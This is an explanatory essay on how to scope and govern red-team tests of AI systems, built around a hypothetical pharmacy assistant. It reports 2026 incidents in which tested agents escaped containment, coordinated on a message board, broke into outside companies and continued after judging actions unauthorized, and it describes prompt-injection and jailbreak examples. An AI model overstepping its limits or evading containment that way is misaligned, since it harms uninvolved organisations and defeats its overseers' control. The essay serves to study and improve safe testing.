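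The SEI's advice is harder to follow for someone testing a model before anyone has built a product with it. Microsoft's team points out that the same model could help a novelist or summarise patients' records, and that the medical use is much riskier. A developer can write threat models for the uses it expects, but a hospital that installs the model has to write its own.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

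Sinha and colleagues base their claim that attackers take the easiest route on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), in which Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues asked whether criminals use the attacks that researchers study. A gradient shows how much each small change to an input would shift a model's output. An attacker who can calculate gradients can find tiny changes that make the model misjudge a picture or file, but the calculation normally requires access to the model's internal numbers.

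The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the software could not confidently classify 9,000 such pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers inspected a small sample of the rest by hand and found that attackers had confused the software with decades-old tricks such as cropping, covering or stretching images.

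A phishing contest from 2021 suggests that counting attempts, the usual way to measure an attack's cost, is misleading. Contestants had to get fake pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The winners' attack was cheaper if only attempts count, but a criminal who pays for people's time might prefer the other one. Apruzzese and colleagues, who discuss the contest, also reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

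The paper also describes Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The outer layers are meant to stop attacks that depend on huge numbers of attempts, and the sender doesn't get an immediate verdict. An attack that works on the innermost model in a laboratory might never reach that model on Facebook.

However, the phishing evidence includes only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would miss an attack good enough to leave the detector confident that the page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues concede, on the question in their title, that "we cannot prove it (yet)". Three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cited their finding that there was no concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients to evade detection.

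Attackers may also get similar results without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how they could make random changes to a file, keep whichever works best and repeat. A weakness that researchers find with gradients may therefore matter even if no attacker calculates them. Attackers can also calculate gradients on an open model, which anyone can download, and then try the resulting attack on a closed product.

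Microsoft's experience supports testing simple attacks first. Its team tested a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers placed malicious instructions over an image, which anyone with basic photo-editing software could do.

### Realistic attacks and new ones

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), which Sinha and colleagues also cite, Javier Rando makes a different complaint. He compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, a contest to label photographs more accurately. He contrasts jailbreak research with the history of the buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker put more data into a program's memory than the program has set aside for it. He writes that after a famous early paper on exploiting this flaw, the important work found fundamentally new ways to exploit it or defend against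 it, and security researchers did not publish hundreds of papers on slight variations.

Rando wants jailbreak researchers to do the same, by attacking defences that someone claims are robust or by studying new kinds of product such as agents. He sees little value in another fictional scenario that tricks a model into answering, because researchers already know that role-play works.

This advice suits researchers but not the pharmacy. Someone who wants the assistant to misbehave will probably start with a role-play prompt from the internet, so the pharmacy's testers should start there too, even though they will learn nothing new about language models. Sinha and colleagues recommend dealing with such "low-hanging fruit" before looking for complex flaws. The SEI and Rando both object to chasing success rates, but the SEI wants more realistic attacks and Rando wants more original ones.

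In a longer version on ICLR Blogposts, a site run by a machine-learning conference, Rando replies to colleagues who think that AI systems are becoming harder to break. He agrees that this is true in practice, but he attributes it mostly to the complicated closed products around the models and warns that people have broken all of them in some way. If he is right, testing the model alone may exaggerate what an outsider can do to the product, and testing the product may hide how fragile the model still is.

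### What attackers did in 2025 and 2026

AI developers have begun to publish the kind of intelligence that the SEI's second remedy requires. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches what the users did with the company's model Claude to entries in ATT&CK.

Most of the users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832, 560 used Claude to develop malware, and about 65 per cent used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network they had entered, but they scored higher than the rest on Anthropic's own risk scale. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may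 explain some of the increase. The sample also leaves out users Anthropic failed to catch and those whose activity it could not describe in enough detail.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes attackers who added AI to their existing ways of working, including a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to be more efficient and make fewer mistakes. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reports that attackers typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different points.

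In an attack on Mexican government systems, the attackers relied heavily on Claude, but according to VentureBeat, when it "hit a wall" they asked ChatGPT how to move through the network. Testing how often one model refuses a request is little help in predicting whether such attackers will be stopped, because a refusal may delay them only as long as it takes to open another chatbot.

These reports mostly cover attacks that people carried out with AI, and they contain much less about attacks on other organisations' AI systems. CrowdStrike, a security company quoted in Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, says that attackers do target the AI systems companies depend on, but its main finding is that they used AI in 2025 to speed up their existing techniques. The pharmacy could use such reports to update its profile of the extortion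 gang. It would find much less about people who tamper with drug leaflets, which is the kind of attack that AI testers specialise in.

### A wargame about drones

A team can also choose attacks by starting from the losses it wants to prevent, which it can list without knowing of any earlier attacker. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, tried this at the SEI with a wargame about a swarm of surveillance drones. Their method, STPA-Sec, adapts a technique for preventing accidents to security. They argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in whether someone intends the harm, so one repair may prevent both.

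The analysis has four steps. The team first lists the losses it has to prevent and the hazards, which are system conditions that could lead to those losses. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Next it looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would create a hazard or necessary commands that never come. Finally, it asks how an attacker could cause these unsafe control actions. In the wargame, one loss was the failure to defend a military base. One hazard was failing to detect an enemy, and one unsafe control action was a drone giving no alert when an unidentified person was present. The red team then had to find ways to suppress the alert.

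In the scenario, one operator supervises the whole swarm with the help of an AI agent. The operator tells the agent what they want, and the agent sends commands to the flight controls through other software. A computer vision model examines the sensor data and reports what it detects.

The defending blue team had a diagram of this design, but the red team had incomplete knowledge, so it worked out what any such drone would have to do: plan a mission, avoid obstacles, turn the plan into actions, fly stably, and recognise and remember anything worth reporting. The blue team's system had all five functions. The teams also listed the same four losses, although the blue team put death and injury first and the red team put the loss of sensitive information first. The blue team overlooked one hazard, that a drone might become uncontrollable.

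The red team proposed several ways to prevent an alert:

- **Disguise.** Enemy soldiers dress as friendly forces, for whom the drone must not raise an alarm. This failed, because the blue team had planned to identify its own people with AprilTags, which are printed markers that a camera can read.
- **Adversarial patches.** The soldiers wear patterns designed to make the vision model overlook them. The blue team had considered training the model on such patterns and processing the images to weaken their effect, but nobody could tell on paper whether this would work. The researchers concluded that it needed a practical test.
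- **Distraction.** The drone automatically leaves its route to investigate anything ambiguous, so the attackers create something ambiguous a safe distance from where they plan to enter. The blue team had no defence, and the attack succeeded.

The red team came up with 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of the 21. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed. The published list names 20 of them, and only about five target an AI model's processing directly, for example by placing a prompt injection in the drones' surroundings. Others involve jamming the radio, draining a battery, stretching very thin wires across a drone's path or flooding the operator with alerts. A tester who only typed prompts to the agent would have missed most of these attacks.

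This was a paper exercise on one scenario. An attack counted as successful if it beat the blue team's plan, and nobody tried it on a working drone. There was also no second red team using ordinary methods for comparison. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec steers red teams towards serious losses and away from an exclusive focus on the AI component. Their results are consistent with this, but a few experienced soldiers might also have thought of the distraction without STPA-Sec.

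### Threats with no history

The main objection to basing tests on threat intelligence is that none exists for new threats. A team that imitates known attackers will be well prepared for past attacks but may miss methods nobody has used yet. This problem is worse for AI, whose abilities change quickly, and worse still if the adversary is the model itself.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 shows how threat intelligence can fall short. The attackers set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to carry out large parts of their intrusions without a person directing each step. Guru and colleagues gave the attackers the maximum risk score of 100, although they used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Every one of the 13,873 actions in the full study fitted an existing ATT&CK category, but ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent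 that links techniques together and decides what to do next. A red team that had copied the attackers' techniques with human operators would have rehearsed the right steps, but perhaps much too slowly. MITRE added techniques involving AI to ATT&CK in October 2026, nearly a year after Anthropic's report.

Sinha and colleagues say that their approach does not rule out speculative threat models, especially for researchers looking for emerging attacks, as long as the models are comprehensive and grounded in reality and the tests follow them accurately. This reasonably answers the objection that the SEI would forbid such work. But in the same discussion they criticise AI red teams for speculating without grounding their threat models in real-world threat intelligence. If "grounded in reality" means the same thing, they rule out most speculative threat models after all, because a threat with no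 history cannot meet that condition. A more generous reading would also accept laboratory evidence, such as the evidence for techniques that MITRE grades as feasible or demonstrated.

Their third remedy creates a further difficulty, because nobody has a good estimate of how likely an unprecedented attack is. Guru and colleagues note that security teams traditionally calculate risk by multiplication:

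risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

Suppose the pharmacy scores each factor from 0 to 10. It gives the saboteur's leaflet 8 for vulnerability, 9 for impact and 0 for threat, because nobody is known to have tried it. Vandalism of its website gets 5, 2 and 6. If the team multiplies the scores, the leaflet gets 0 and the vandalism 60, so the team would test the website and ignore the attack that could poison a patient. Guru and colleagues add three similar components in their own scoring, so that a zero in one does not make the total zero. Adding the pharmacy's scores gives the leaflet 17 and the vandalism 13.

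But addition can rank a far-fetched disaster above an ordinary burglary simply because the disaster would be so terrible. Guru and colleagues also say that their scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed. A red team cannot use either formula to decide how to divide its time between known attackers and imagined ones, and the SEI's reply does not settle this either. A sensible team would probably spend most of its time on attacks that criminals already use, and reserve a fixed share for those that have worked only in research or that an analysis of losses identifies.

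The explicit threat model that the SEI insists on is most useful for the imagined attacks, because it lets other people check the assumptions. If the pharmacy's testers write that a saboteur can edit the leaflets, the pharmacist may be able to tell them that the assistant reads only from a locked archive. The testers can then drop the idea or ask who can unlock the archive.

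## Permission, limits and legal protection for testers

A red team needs permission to imitate an attacker, because breaking into a computer without authority is a crime in most countries and good intentions may not be a defence. Security teams therefore agree on rules of engagement before testing begins. SANS, a security training organisation, offers testers a planning worksheet intended to keep them out of prison. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* also warns of "scope creep", in which the job grows beyond what the client agreed to.

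### What the rules contain

NIST's testing guide dates from 2008 and is still a useful model. Under its scheme, every assessment needs a plan that covers scope, staff, logistics, data and incidents. Rules of engagement also authorise acts that the organisation normally forbids, such as attacking its computers. The pharmacy and its red team might agree on these terms:

| Clause | What the pharmacy might agree | What the clause prevents |
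|---|---|---|
| Written authority | The owner signs, and so does the company that hosts the website | The police or the hosting company treat the testers as criminals |
| Scope | The website, the laptops and the prescription database, each listed by address | The testers attack a stranger's computer by mistake |
| Forbidden actions | Nobody alters a prescription | A patient gets the wrong medicine because of the test |
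| Emergency contacts | Two people on each side answer the phone at any hour | The website stays down because nobody can reach the testers |
| Stop conditions | The testers halt if a system fails or they find a real intruder | The test makes a real emergency worse |
| Data handling | The testers encrypt any records they copy and delete them afterwards | The test itself becomes a data breach |
| Reporting | The testers phone in critical flaws at once and write up the rest later | A dangerous flaw stays open for weeks while they finish the report |

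If a test's scope is given as a list of public addresses, NIST advises testers to check that every address belongs to the client. If some of the client's systems sit on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. NIST also recommends listing the systems that testers must leave alone, such as a payroll database that the organisation cannot risk losing.

Written permission gives testers little protection if the person who signed it lacked the authority to do so. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two employees of the security firm Coalfire inside the county courthouse at night. The state's judicial branch had hired the firm to test its security, including that of its buildings. In the sheriff's view, the courthouse belonged to the county, so the state could not authorise anyone to break into it. Prosecutors dropped the charges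 in early 2020.

The clause on incidents has to specify whether testers must stop if they come across a real intruder, when they may start again, and who decides. NIST recommends stopping until someone with authority approves a restart, although in many cases only the work on the affected systems has to stop. In a covert test, if the defenders raise the alarm, someone who knows about the test also has to step in before they report a breach to outsiders. Testers should record every command and when they ran it. If the pharmacy's website crashes that afternoon, the log will help establish whether they caused it.

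These limits make a test less realistic. NIST acknowledges that testers often have to work within set hours, while real attackers don't. Nor would an attacker avoid the payroll database because it was off limits to testers. A client who reads that the red team failed to get in therefore needs to know what the rules kept the team from trying.

### Threat-led tests of European banks

European financial regulators have turned this kind of agreement into a formal procedure. In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for using intelligence about likely attackers to design red-team tests of banks and other financial firms. National authorities could choose whether to adopt it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the firms that authorities select to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years.

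The test targets critical functions, such as payments, on the bank's live systems. A small control team inside the bank manages the risks, and the defenders aren't told about the test. An outside intelligence provider works out who would plausibly attack the bank, and the testers then spend at least twelve weeks carrying out scenarios based on that work. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login, so that they don't spend the whole test trying to get in. The head of the control team can suspend the test if it endangers data or services.

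Afterwards the testers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank draws up a plan for repairs. The authority then issues an attestation, which lets supervisors in other EU countries accept the test without repeating it. DORA also requires the testers to have a good reputation, proven expertise and professional indemnity insurance. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use external testers.

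AI developers have no close equivalent to the supervisor in this arrangement. A bank cannot quietly drop an embarrassing scenario, because the authority reviews the scope and follows the test. An AI developer usually decides what to test, whom to invite and what to publish. The full procedure would be hard to copy, however, because a bank can list its critical functions, while the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know everything its customers will use it for.

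### What host and red team owe each other

Sinha and colleagues at the SEI describe the duties in a security test as mutual. The host sets the scope, the desired outcome and the threats that matter most, while the red team contributes its experience and puts the host's goals first. The host gives reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith and lets them publish their findings after a grace period. The testers stay within the agreed bounds and follow the host's disclosure policy. Both sides agree in advance who will inform anyone else affected by a flaw.

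Testers and the organizations that host them depend on each other. Testers who expect to be sued will probably keep quiet about what they find, and an organization that expects testers to take its flaws to the press will not give them access.

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming has not shown the same commitment. AI developers' usage policies often do not protect good-faith security research, and researchers often ignore standard disclosure practices. This evidence is mostly about outsiders, who have no host to negotiate with. A student who types jailbreaks into a public chatbot is bound only by the terms of service, which the developer wrote for customers. Testers hired by a developer have contracts, so the SEI's complaint is less well supported for them.

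Rules for AI tests also have to cover details that a security contract may leave out. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from The AI Research Center, recommends recording the version of the model, its instructions and filters, the tools and documents it can reach, and whether it remembers earlier conversations. Without these details, the pharmacy could pay to test an assistant that differs from the one it installs. The essay also recommends naming the decision the test should inform and who will make it.

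Hoda Heidari, one of Sinha's co-authors, proposed a similar list at a workshop summarised in Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024). She wanted organisers to settle the threat model and the criteria for success beforehand, and to ask whether the testers' time and computing power match a real adversary's.

The essay recommends fixing the target, the boundary and the conditions for stopping, and letting testers choose their methods within those limits. This is its answer to the objection that so many rules will make testers predictable. Good penetration tests already work this way, and nothing about AI seems to make it harder when the testers are people.

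### Researchers whom nobody invited

The lack of protection is most obvious for independent researchers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) argued that developers' terms of service and their enforcement discourage safety research, because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. They proposed that developers commit to a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who do research in good faith and follow accepted disclosure rules. They also proposed a technical safe harbour, which would protect the same people from account suspension.

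The technical part addresses a problem that is worse in AI than in security. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will recommend a lethal dose has to ask for one, and an automated filter cannot easily tell the researcher from a poisoner. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let trusted universities and non-profits vet researchers, or offer independent review of suspensions. Both ideas require time and money, and vetting could exclude capable people with no institutional affiliation, but without some such check any criminal could claim to be doing research.

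Adoption of legal protections for AI testers has been patchy. HackerOne, which runs firms' reward programmes for people who report flaws, published a safe harbour for good-faith AI research in January 2026, but it protects researchers only where a company has adopted it. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid selected outsiders to look for "universal" jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many forbidden questions. Such schemes give legal cover to people the developer picks, on the subject it picks, so they are of little use to someone who wants to study, for example, whether a model gives worse medical advice to poor people.

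A developer can promise not to sue researchers, but even a generous safe harbour cannot bind a public prosecutor or give permission to attack someone else's computer. If a researcher's prompt makes a pharmacy's AI assistant reveal a customer's order, the model's developer may overlook the jailbreak, but the pharmacy or the customer could still sue.

### The agents that left their test environments

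In 2026, during developers' own tests, AI agents attacked the computers of companies that had not given permission. The agents were the ones being tested, but like penetration testers they had to break into a system, in order to retrieve a hidden piece of information.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents that were stuck got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and looked for answers in other people's systems. They took over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. They then entered Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained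 some private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging system. A research model for internal use only was responsible for most of this activity. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data and its products were unaffected.

Hugging Face went to the police before it knew where the attack came from, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). The scale became clearer in August, when two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their investigation. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

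*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed chances to prevent the breach, overlooking some warning signs and failing to act on others. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On July 5, after agents had overloaded an internal service, security staff opened an incident, closed the route they knew about and later rebuilt the service. The tests then resumed, and within a week the agents were inside Hugging Face. The leaders in charge of the response had not known the significance of what the other team had seen.

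OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, across three different models, Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. An outside contractor, Irregular, provided the test environments. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

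- **A real company with a fictional name.** The contractor had invented a target whose name matched a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In all four, the model's written reasoning eventually acknowledged that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- **Malicious software in public.** Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful program on a public site, believing the site to be part of the exercise. Fifteen real systems ran the program within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
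- **A search for other targets.** An internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic had reached two organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. In September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case.

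Both companies changed their procedures. OpenAI locked away the research model, paused some aspects of training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026) and began building more isolated test environments with tighter limits on internet access and closer monitoring. In its technical report, OpenAI also promises regular automated security tests and a central process for handling incidents. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review found the first suspicious runs. It has since promised to monitor its tests continuously and check its contractors more rigorously, and it has opened talks with METR about an independent review.

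### Were these safety tests?

CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026) summarizes the view of Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon professor who runs the AI security company Gray Swan AI. He argues that the escapes happened in tests of cyber capability with the "guardrails off", not in safety testing. The companies' reports largely support him. Both companies had removed safeguards that protect their public products to measure everything the models could do.

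Anthropic had removed the filters and monitoring it puts around released models, but the models it tested had still gone through safety training, so "guardrails off" slightly overstates the case. At OpenAI, the trouble started before the July tests, during training runs in May and June, when agents first found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. A company that tightened only its cybersecurity tests would have missed those early signs. Capability tests are also not very distinct from safety tests, since developers use them to decide which safeguards a model needs.

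Whether the agents had "gone rogue" is more contentious. Booth reports that observers called the OpenAI case the first real instance of AI escaping human control, which researchers had feared for years. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, rejects this reading and argues that self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong remedies. Anthropic's cases fit her view better than OpenAI's do, because Claude used an unblocked route that people had told it did not exist, while OpenAI's agents defeated controls meant to contain them. She also wrote in July, before OpenAI published reasoning in which agents noted that they might be exceeding their task.

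Ordinary security contract clauses would have dealt with much of this. Following NIST's advice to check who owns each address could have exposed the real company behind the fictional name. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where Claude could look, and Anthropic now thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. At OpenAI, the relevant clauses were those on contacts and stopping. If one person had received both teams' observations and had the authority to approve a restart, the tests might not have resumed in July. These failures in how people worked together show that the SEI's complaint about accountability also applies to tests that developers run themselves or commission from a contractor.

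### The European Commission and the research exemption

The incidents raised the question of who is liable when a test harms an outsider (The Record, *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*). By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). In early December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, possibly before the end of the month.

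The Next Web adds that some lawyers think the EU's AI Act does not cover such tests. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. This exemption helps OpenAI most, because the model mainly responsible was a research model it never meant to release. But the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the tests involved Hugging Face's real servers.

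The companies can reply that they never intended to test anything there. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data, and an accidental break-in fits this definition badly. But it would be odd if a developer could rely on an exemption for laboratory work after its experiment had left the laboratory, and odder still if careless containment put the developer in a better position than a properly planned field trial would. The exemption is also less useful for any model that was already on sale at the time of the test. It applies only to the AI Act and doesn't give anyone permission to break into a computer.

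### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Rules of engagement also determine whom testers may talk to. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

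The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals was discouraging staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

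An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right. A developer has legitimate secrets, and a researcher could be careless with them while doing useful work. But an outside evaluator depends on staff who will tell it things their managers might prefer to keep quiet. A written agreement between developer and evaluator could specify what staff may share, through which channel, and who settles disputes. It would not have guaranteed a fair outcome here, but both sides could have argued over its terms rather than over a breach of trust. Under DORA, the supervisor follows the bank's test directly, so it doesn't have to rely on what individual employees feel free to pass on.

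### When the tester is an AI agent

A human tester stays within the scope partly because leaving it could end their career or send them to prison. An AI agent faces neither penalty, and the company that runs it is responsible for any damage it causes. A rule addressed to the agent is therefore only an instruction, which it might not follow.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that instructions help but cannot be relied on. One of OpenAI's agents reasoned that using Hugging Face's systems was "arguably unauthorized", then cited its goal as a reason to continue. Another paused over running unauthorised code there until a different agent posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. In a human red team, only a named person at the host could have given that approval. A developer that wants agents to ask before they act has to send the answer through a channel that other agents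 can't write to.

Telling an agent that nothing around it is real is also unsafe. Anthropic later put two newer models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. They took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at "concerning rates", and only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because it was in fact simulated, the result may not carry over to real systems. It suggests, though, that a prompt should list what the agent may attack and tell it to stop if it finds itself anywhere else. An agent that is told it has no internet access has a reason to treat anything it reaches as a permitted target.

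The rest depends on technical limits. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* points out that authorising a model to attack one target does not limit where it goes, and that an agent sent against a company's own systems may also attack its suppliers. The security firm advises assuming that an agent can reach the whole internet until the containment has been shown to prevent it. For the pharmacy, this would mean giving the agent a copy of the website filled with invented customers, on a network with no outside connection, and having someone try to break out of that network before the test begins. Any passwords the agent receives should work only inside the copy.

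Someone also has to watch the agent and be able to stop it. Capability tests need a model that doesn't refuse to attack, but that model can still be supervised. According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails in its products would have detected the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe. A monitor that halted a run only when the agent tried to leave the test environment would not lower the score of an agent that stayed inside it. Developers should also decide which actions require approval, according to Kok Tin Gan, head of the security firm NyxLab, who is quoted in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

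An agent also needs a way to give up. OpenAI found that its agents rarely abandoned a task, even when it looked impossible, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. During the attack, 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. Limiting agents' effort and accepting "I can't solve this" as an answer would remove some of the pressure to look for a solution in someone else's database.

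None of these limits is certain to hold. Containment is itself software, and OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown flaws. The company's report therefore calls for controls that work independently, so that one failure doesn't give an agent access to everything. In *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asks for systems with "limits we can test, and actions we can always contain". Testing the limits is more achievable than always containing the actions, because a red team can attack the container before anyone puts an agent in it.

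Tighter containment also makes the test less informative. If an agent attacks a sealed copy of the pharmacy, the test cannot show whether the real staff would notice. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how much realism is worth the risk. For now, a cautious pharmacy could let the agent look for flaws in the copy, then have human testers, who can sign the rules of engagement, try the promising flaws on the live system.

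## What counts as a flaw, who is told and whether it can be fixed

When a red team makes a system misbehave, somebody has to decide whether it has found a flaw, tell the people who can repair it, and get the repair to everyone affected. Computer security has a settled procedure for this, based on the idea of a vulnerability. A vulnerability is usually defined as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, whether the owner wrote the policy down or assumed it. A web server that lets strangers read the pharmacy's prescription database has a vulnerability, even if the pharmacy never wrote a rule against it.

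### Three cases at the pharmacy

Suppose the pharmacy's AI assistant can issue refunds. A thief emails a complaint containing a hidden instruction to send $400 to the thief's account, and the assistant sends it. This prompt injection easily fits the definition, because the thief has got round the pharmacy's policy that refunds go to the customer who paid. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes real prompt-injection flaws in ChatGPT that fit just as clearly, because they could have given an attacker private information from users' chat histories without permission.

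In the second case, a customer uses a jailbreak to make the assistant explain how to cook an illegal drug. The customer has taken no money or data, and was allowed to type whatever they liked. They have broken only the developer's rule about what the model should say, and it is debatable whether that is a security policy.

In the third case, the assistant recommends weaker pain relief to customers with foreign-sounding names than to others who describe the same symptoms. Nobody has attacked anything, so this is not a vulnerability in the usual sense, though it could do more harm than a stolen refund. A tester would struggle to spot the bias in a single answer and would have to compare many conversations that differ only in the name.

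*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader word "flaw" for any violation of an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. All three cases are flaws in this sense. The paper also notes that safety engineers tend to call a condition that may lead to harm a "hazard", while security professionals call it a "vulnerability". An "incident" is an event that has already caused harm.

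### Models without a specification

The refund case is easy because the pharmacy can say exactly what its refund software should do. Such a statement is called a specification, and programmers can usually write one. For example, a login page must refuse every wrong password, so a page that accepts one clearly has a bug.

Nobody has a specification like this for a language model. Developers publish usage policies and general principles that clearly rule out some answers, but they can't list the right reply to every possible message. The right reply may also depend on facts the model cannot check. A nurse has good reasons to ask about the lethal dose of a painkiller, but someone in despair could type the same question. Training makes a refusal likely but doesn't guarantee it. A tester whose jailbreak works once in 500 attempts may therefore have found a new flaw, or may have measured a failure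 rate that the developer already accepts.

The biased answer is even harder to classify, because people disagree about what a fair answer would be. If some patients respond differently to a drug, giving everyone the same advice could be the mistake.

Ordinary software has disputed cases too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, lists questions that maintainers ask about a reported vulnerability, such as whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and whether the problem lies outside the project's security boundary. Maintainers can accept that a bug is real and still decide that it isn't a vulnerability. But they know what their program is supposed to protect, and they can base their arguments on that.

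*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed something similar for models. Developers would extend their model cards, the documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs. A finder could then report that a model departs from its card, and an independent panel would rule on disputed reports. But a developer could write a card so vague that nothing would count as a departure.

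### From private report to public warning

Security researchers normally report a vulnerability through coordinated disclosure, in which the vendor hears first and the public later. The standard guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center, a part of the SEI that passes reports between finders and vendors. It runs to 121 pages, according to HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. In the refund case, the steps might go like this:

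1. A researcher discovers that hidden text can make the assistant pay out, and repeats the attack to make sure.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the company that sells the assistant, since other shops probably use it too. If the company doesn't answer, or if several vendors have the same flaw, the researcher can ask a coordinator to step in.
3. The vendor reproduces the attack and judges how serious it is.
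4. The vendor writes a fix. The researcher usually sets a deadline, often 90 days, after which they will publish anyway.
5. The vendor publishes an advisory that tells customers what was wrong and which version is safe.
6. The pharmacy and the other customers install the update. The researcher may hold back the full technical details for a few more weeks to give them time.

The advisory usually carries a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Each CVE entry identifies one flaw in one product, giving vendors, customers and scanning tools a shared reference for it. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers. CPO Magazine describes guidance that encourages any organisation expecting regular reports to consider becoming a numbering authority.

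A second list, the Common Weakness Enumeration or CWE, covers classes of mistake. CWE-918, for example, is server-side request forgery, the kind of flaw that Microsoft's red team found in a video application. Anthropic (2026) lists another instance, CVE-2026-46348 in the social network software Mastodon, among the flaws found by Claude. Mastodon's developers can fix that flaw with an update, but nobody can fix the whole class, because programmers will go on making the same mistake in new products. The CWE list also has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427.

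### CERT's experience with AI

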